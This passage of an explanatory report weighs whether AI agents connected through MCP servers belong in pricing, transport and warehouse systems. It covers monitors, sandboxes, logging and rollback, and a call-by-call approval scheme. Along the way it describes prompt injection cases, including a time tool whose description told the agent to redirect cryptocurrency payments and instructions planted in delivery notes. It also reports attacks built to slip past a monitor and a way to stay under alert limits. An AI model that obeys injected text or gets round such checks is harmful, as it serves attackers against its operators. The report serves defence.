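| Qwen3 8B | 58 | 7 | 110 | 106 |

The monitor blocked most of the harmful actions, and each model completed only four fewer ordinary tasks with it in place. But it needs a complete record of what the agent has done. When the researchers removed parts of the record, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell to 76.7%, because the monitor also blocked calls it couldn't assess. A company whose pricing, transport and warehouse systems come from different vendors may have similar gaps in its records. In a separate test with attacks designed to evade the monitor, 12 of 120 harmful actions went through.

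### Sandboxes for servers

A malicious server program can do damage without steering the agent, particularly if it runs on an employee's computer. Running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, limits which files, network addresses and other resources it can use.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox for MCP servers. Each server comes with a list of the types of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user approves particular folders and addresses, and the sandbox blocks everything else. The server's code doesn't need to change.

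AgentBound stopped nine attacks in tests with malicious and vulnerable servers. In one of them, a fake Google Maps server tried to contact an attacker's address instead of Google's. AgentBound didn't stop attacks that stayed within the permitted access. For example, the description of one server's time-checking tool contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server.

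The sandbox delayed server startup by at most about 0.4 seconds and each later operation by less than a millisecond. Bühler and colleagues measured these delays, but not how many ordinary tasks would fail because of missing permissions. They did ask developers to review automatically generated access lists for 96 servers. The developers who gave a verdict accepted 80.9% of the lists, but nearly three-quarters of those contacted never replied. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

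### Limits on outgoing data

Limits on where a program can send data are especially useful against data theft. In one AgentBound test, a malicious server read a login key but couldn't send it out because the sandbox had blocked its network access.

These limits fail when the attacker can use a permitted destination. The postmark-mcp server had to contact Postmark to send any email. It could have added the attacker as a blind-copy recipient in the same request, so a list of approved network addresses probably wouldn't have stopped the copy. A check on each email's recipients could have, if it examined the message after the server had changed it.

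AgentBound installs a server's package before it restricts the network, so a package that runs code during installation, as the fake PostgreSQL server did, might still send data out. The sandbox would limit what data it could find. A company could avoid this by downloading and reviewing packages first, then installing them without network access.

The distributor can't sandbox its carrier-status service, which runs on another company's computers, but it can limit what its agent sends there, for example by allowing only a shipment number. It could also restrict the agent's email tool to the customer's address on the order. Otherwise, a steered agent could email carrier rates to an outsider even if the distributor had blocked every unfamiliar network address.

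### Logs, rollback and revocation

Some hostile calls will get through, so staff need to be able to find the changes, stop further ones and restore the correct records. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only basic operating data. For a suspicious carrier assignment, the distributor would need a record of:

- the planner's original request
- the tool definitions and results that the model had read
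- the exact call and the name of anyone who approved it
- the old and new values in the TMS

The software that carries out the calls should create this record, because a steered agent's own account may be false.

Staff should cut off the agent's write access before they correct the records, because an agent still following hostile text could change restored prices again. Since MCP has no procedure for canceling a token early, disabling the agent's account in the pricing engine or TMS may be quickest. Staff should also disconnect the hostile service and end any conversation that contains its text. Canceling only the service's credential would leave that text in the model's context.

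Staff can then use the log to roll back the agent's changes. Restoring a full backup from that morning would also erase legitimate changes other people had made since. Neither method can recall goods already shipped from the warehouse, so staff would have to contact customers and carriers separately.

Faster detection reduces the loss in direct proportion. In the pricing example, it would have this effect:

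| Time to detection | Loss without limits | Loss with both limits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $24,000,000 | $6,000 |
| 1 hour | $6,000,000 | $1,500 |
| 15 minutes | $1,500,000 | $375 |

The limits can also speed up detection. If the agent tries to change a 201st item or cut a price by 40%, the system can refuse the call and alert staff immediately. An attacker who knows the limits could avoid the alert by cutting only 200 prices by 5% each. At $1,500 an hour, the loss would reach $36,000 after a day and $252,000 after a week. The distributor could catch this by comparing every price each day with the last approved one, which would limit the loss to about $36,000 if sales stayed the same.

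## Whether agents should have write access to critical operational systems

The case against giving agents write access to pricing, transport and warehouse systems has four premises:

1. Over time, an attacker will compromise at least one of the agent's connections.
2. A compromised connection can steer the agent.
3. A steered agent's permissions serve the attacker.
4. In operational systems, harm can outrun correction.

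Agents should not have write access to pricing, transport or warehouse systems. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners comes close to this position. It advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems.

The conclusion could be wrong even if all four premises are true, because they establish that an attack is possible, but not how often one would succeed or what a company would lose by keeping its agents read-only. Companies already accept a similar risk when they give employees keys to the warehouse, knowing that one of them may someday steal from it. The argument therefore depends on how likely each step is and how much damage it could do, and the available restrictions limit some steps much more than others.

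### Premise 1: an attacker will compromise a connection

Small chances add up. Suppose each of the plumbing distributor's five connections has a 2% chance of compromise in any year, independent of the others. The chance that an attacker compromises at least one is:

$$1 - 0.98^{5} \approx 9.6\% \text{ in one year} \qquad 1 - 0.98^{25} \approx 39.7\% \text{ in five years}$$

The 2% figure is invented, and it is far too low for the email connection, because anyone who knows the address can send the agent hostile text at any time.

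Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24, 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use software, originally designed for authorized security testing, in which AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

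Individual cases support this. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports the country's first five confirmed attacks using AI agents, of which four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes a hacker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies while a researcher watched.

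In these cases the attackers used agents rather than attacking a company's own agent. The rise matters here because tool connections have the kinds of weakness that attackers' agents find quickly. The NCSC's examples were a forgotten key and an unprotected interface, either of which might once have gone unnoticed for years. Zhou and colleagues found that about 40% of the MCP servers they could reach had no access control.

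The first premise holds despite the objection that it is true of anything connected to a network and that careful companies can keep the chance low. The NCSC does support the point about careful companies. It said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools make enough noise for defenders to detect them easily, and that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Approved server lists, pinned definitions and short-lived tokens all help, but none of them stops a stranger from typing an instruction into a delivery note.

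### Premise 2: the connection can steer the agent

The best models now resist nearly all the attacks in some tests. In Shaikh and Montaruli's experiments, 0.4% of attacks worked against Claude Fable 5, compared with about half against Amazon Nova Pro. A company might therefore hope to make the second premise almost false by choosing a resistant model.

A low success rate per attempt offers less protection when an attacker can try repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 0.4% chance, 200 attempts would give the attacker a 55% chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably lower, because published success rates for repeated attacks rose more slowly than independence would predict. But none of the tests used freight tasks, where a hostile request may be harder to recognize. Attackers may also improve, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt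 Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for planting instructions in material that agents read.

Designs such as CaMeL, which keep untrusted text away from the planning model, protect an agent better than model choice alone, though the agent completes fewer tasks and can still be given false data. The distributor could also measure its own risk by attacking its agent on a copy of the TMS with invented carriers. Experiments support the second premise well in general, but until someone publishes such a test, its probability for freight, prices and stock is unknown.

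### Premise 3: the agent's permissions serve the attacker

The third premise is hard to deny, since the TMS can't distinguish a call steered by an attacker from a legitimate one. But a company can dispute how much an attacker gains from those permissions. Splitting the distributor's agent into four means a hostile carrier-status service can reach at most two write tools instead of six. In the pricing example, two limits reduced a four-hour loss from $24 million to $6,000.

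Such limits work less well for freight, where a single call can be enough to lose a load. But the average recorded cargo theft is worth almost $450,000, so letting the agent rebook only loads worth less than $20,000 would keep most of that value out of an attacker's reach. A planner would then have to handle all the more expensive loads.

### Premise 4: harm can outrun correction

Attackers can do a lot before anyone looks at an alert. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker planted hidden access programs on three servers within 13 minutes. In a warehouse, that would also be long enough to release a fraudulent order and have a crane retrieve the goods.

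Still, staff can correct many operational changes in time. They can restore a stock count, and a wrongly held order can usually ship the next day. The premise is strongest for goods that have shipped, money that has been paid out and information that has left the company. It also leaves out the harm from waiting. If a carrier cancels at 2 a.m. and the agent can't rebook until a planner arrives at 8, the builder may not get the copper pipe that day, even without an attack.

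A limit on each change slows the loss and so gives staff more time, and an independent check gives them a reason to look. Neither recovers a load that a driver has already handed to a thief, so the premise holds almost fully for calls that can lead to such a theft.

### Whether ordinary integrations carry the same risk

Companies connected these systems to one another long before they had agents. A carrier's software may already send status updates to the transport management system, which may rebook late loads by a fixed rule. If this existing software has write access, refusing agents the same access could look inconsistent.

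Much of the risk is the same for agents and ordinary scripts. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have been harvesting access tokens for AI services, but a stolen TMS token is equally useful whether the company issued it to an agent or to a nightly script. Malicious packages can also run without any action by an agent. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and launched malware on Windows computers before the agent made its first tool call.

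| Event | Ordinary integration | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals its token | The thief can do whatever the token permits | The same |
| An attacker hijacks a package it uses | The attacker's code runs where the company installed it | The same |
| A carrier feed reports a false delay | It rebooks the load if its rule requires that | It rebooks the load if its instructions require that |
| A delivery note contains an instruction | It stores or forwards the note as text | It may follow the instruction |
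| An attacker controls its input | The program's fixed steps limit the result | The result may involve any write tool the agent has |

The last two rows list what the agent adds. A program that links a company's systems may have as many credentials as an agent, but its developers decide in advance which data goes where. An agent decides this during the task, after reading text from outsiders, which makes the combination of permissions dangerous.

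If agents have no write access, fixed programs can handle some decisions, but many return to planners, who are also easy to deceive. The hackers in the cargo theft cases got in by phishing employees. Agents differ mainly in scale. Text that steers one company's agent may also steer other companies' agents that use the same model, and a deceived agent can change hundreds of records in the time a planner takes to change one. However, a company can force every tool call an agent makes through a program that checks it. Planners who can bypass such checks by phoning a carrier are harder to constrain.

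The joint guidance advises companies to handle agent security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks because AI systems are software and face many of the same threats. The NSA helped write that guidance, but its own MCP guide also warns that agentic systems bring "novel and systemic risks" that established defenses don't adequately address. Its examples are agents that call new tools while running, agents that trust one another's output without checking it, and text that leaks from one task into another.

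The two documents are compatible, since the NSA also considers authentication, authorization and input checks necessary, and the joint guidance calls for controls specific to AI. Existing practice covers the first two rows of the table well, and suppliers are extending it to MCP. According to TechInformed, Google Cloud offers detailed permissions, audit logs and a prompt injection filter for its remote MCP servers. The NSA's warning applies to the last two rows, where a call may be harmful even if every login and permission is valid.

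### The public record

As of early December 2026, no public report describes an attack through an agent's connection into a pricing, transport or warehouse system. The closest known case happened at Mittwald, a German web hosting company, which disclosed it in November. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in the company's MCP server, which customers use to connect their AI assistants to the platform where they manage their websites. The attacker compromised 56 customer projects and went undetected for eight days.

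The Mittwald case is evidence for the first premise because it shows that an attacker can get from an MCP server into the systems behind it. It is not evidence for the second, because the account describes a flaw in the server and does not describe anyone steering a customer's assistant. A similar flaw in an ordinary programming interface could have had the same result. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI because some steps were only seconds apart, but conventional scripts can also work that fast.

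Other cases each show part of the attack. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) describes flaws that security researchers found in a major retailer's AI shopping assistant and could chain together, not an actual attack. The Hacker News covered a live Alibaba Cloud service that used prompts to try to instruct other people's agents, with no known effect on a business record.

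There are several possible reasons why no case has been reported. Few agents may have had write access for long, or their defenses may be working. Thieves may prefer phishing, which already gets them into freight accounts. Attacks may also have gone unrecognized. For example, a company whose agent booked a thief's truck might have reported an ordinary cargo theft.

Better logs would help, but they are difficult to keep. According to the joint guidance, agents' long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce very large logs, with much material that is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight. When several agents share a task, such as approving a payment, fragmented logs can hide which agent caused an error.

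The absence of public reports is evidence against frequent, visible attacks but very weak evidence against rare or quiet ones. Suppose 1,000 companies had agents with write access for a year, and the public would learn of one successful attack in ten. For an annual attack rate $r$, the expected number of public reports is $1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times r$, or $100r$. The chance of seeing none is about $e^{-100r}$, which stays above 5% as long as $r$ is below about 3%. Zero reports would therefore be consistent with up to about 30 successful attacks. A rate of 20% would produce about 20 public reports, so seeing none would be strong evidence against a rate that high. Both starting figures are invented, but other plausible values lead to the same conclusion.

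### What companies already allow, and what they gain

Many companies have gone further than the agencies advise. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational* (2026) reports a November survey of nearly 2,000 supply chain and warehouse professionals in 21 countries. Mecalux, which sells warehouse systems, ran the survey with a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Of the respondents' organizations, 56% reported using agentic AI at large scale or with full integration, and 57% expected AI to make over a quarter of their day-to-day warehouse decisions on its own by 2028.

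The survey also asked where agents make decisions without human approval:

| Type of decision | Share of agentic use cases |
|---|---|
| Inventory movements | 51% |
| Data corrections | 42% |
| Customer-facing commitments | 22% |
| Financial decisions | 12% |

These are shares of the uses that respondents described, not of companies. The 51% also doesn't measure the share of agents with write access, because an autonomous decision about inventory may not involve a language model calling a WMS through MCP. Still, the figures show that companies give agents more freedom inside the warehouse than over money, which broadly matches the fourth premise. Data corrections are the exception that should worry them, since a false correction can hide a theft.

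About three-quarters of the applications had been at their current stage for less than a year. Respondents reported at least moderate improvement in 81% of agentic use cases, but significant, quantified and documented gains in only 36%. Where they could estimate the gain, it was typically about 20% on the main measure. Organizations with comprehensive, enforced rules for AI reported documented gains in agentic AI about twice as often as those without (46% against 23%). This correlation doesn't show that the rules caused the gains, because well-run companies may be better at both.

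The main benefit claimed for autonomy is speed. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, write that detecting a disruption, deciding what to do and acting on it once took days and can now take minutes. Metzger leads industry AI at SAP, which sells such systems. They cite estimates from the consulting firm McKinsey that agents have the potential to reduce the cost of goods sold by 4–7% and raise supply chain productivity by 20–50%. They also warn that a badly governed system can make wrong decisions faster and at greater scale, and that many companies with similar data and software could rush to the same suppliers or carriers.

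Write access may account for little of the time an agent saves. A read-only agent can notice a late load, compare carriers and prepare the booking, leaving a planner to approve it. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took a median of 33.2 seconds per decision with the most informative approval screen. At that pace, a planner would need 22 minutes to approve 40 rebookings a day, but more than 18 hours to approve 2,000 price changes. Write access is therefore most useful for large numbers of small changes and for nights when nobody is on duty, and least useful for a few valuable loads during office hours.

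### Deciding call by call

The agencies' advice allows for this distinction. They tell companies to classify an agent's actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, and they describe extra approval for high-stakes actions. This seems to conflict with their instruction to use agents only for low-risk tasks. That instruction most likely applies only for now, since the agencies also recommend expanding an agent's access in stages and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

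The four premises support a ban on some calls and not on others, even within one tool. Holding an order for a day usually costs little, while releasing a fraudulent one can lose the goods. For the distributor, the division might look like this:

| Write tool | The agent may act alone | A person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Change a price | Small cuts on a limited number of items | Anything beyond the limits |
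| Adjust a stock count | Small corrections within a daily total | Larger corrections, or repeated ones for the same item |
| Hold or release an order | Hold a few orders | Release any order |
| Assign a carrier | Low-value loads, with carriers that have a long record | All other loads |
| Change a delivery stop | Addresses already on the customer's account | Any new address |
| Send a message | Fixed wording to the address on the order | Any other text or recipient |

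The entries are judgments, and a company with thinner margins or more valuable goods would set different limits. Someone who steals a customer's account could also add an address to it before the agent acts, so the distributor would need to delay the use of new addresses.

Before allowing any of these calls, the distributor could run the agent for a few months with read access only and compare its proposals with what the planners did. This would show how much time write access would save and how often the agent makes mistakes. It would show how the agent behaves under attack only if the distributor also had someone attack it.
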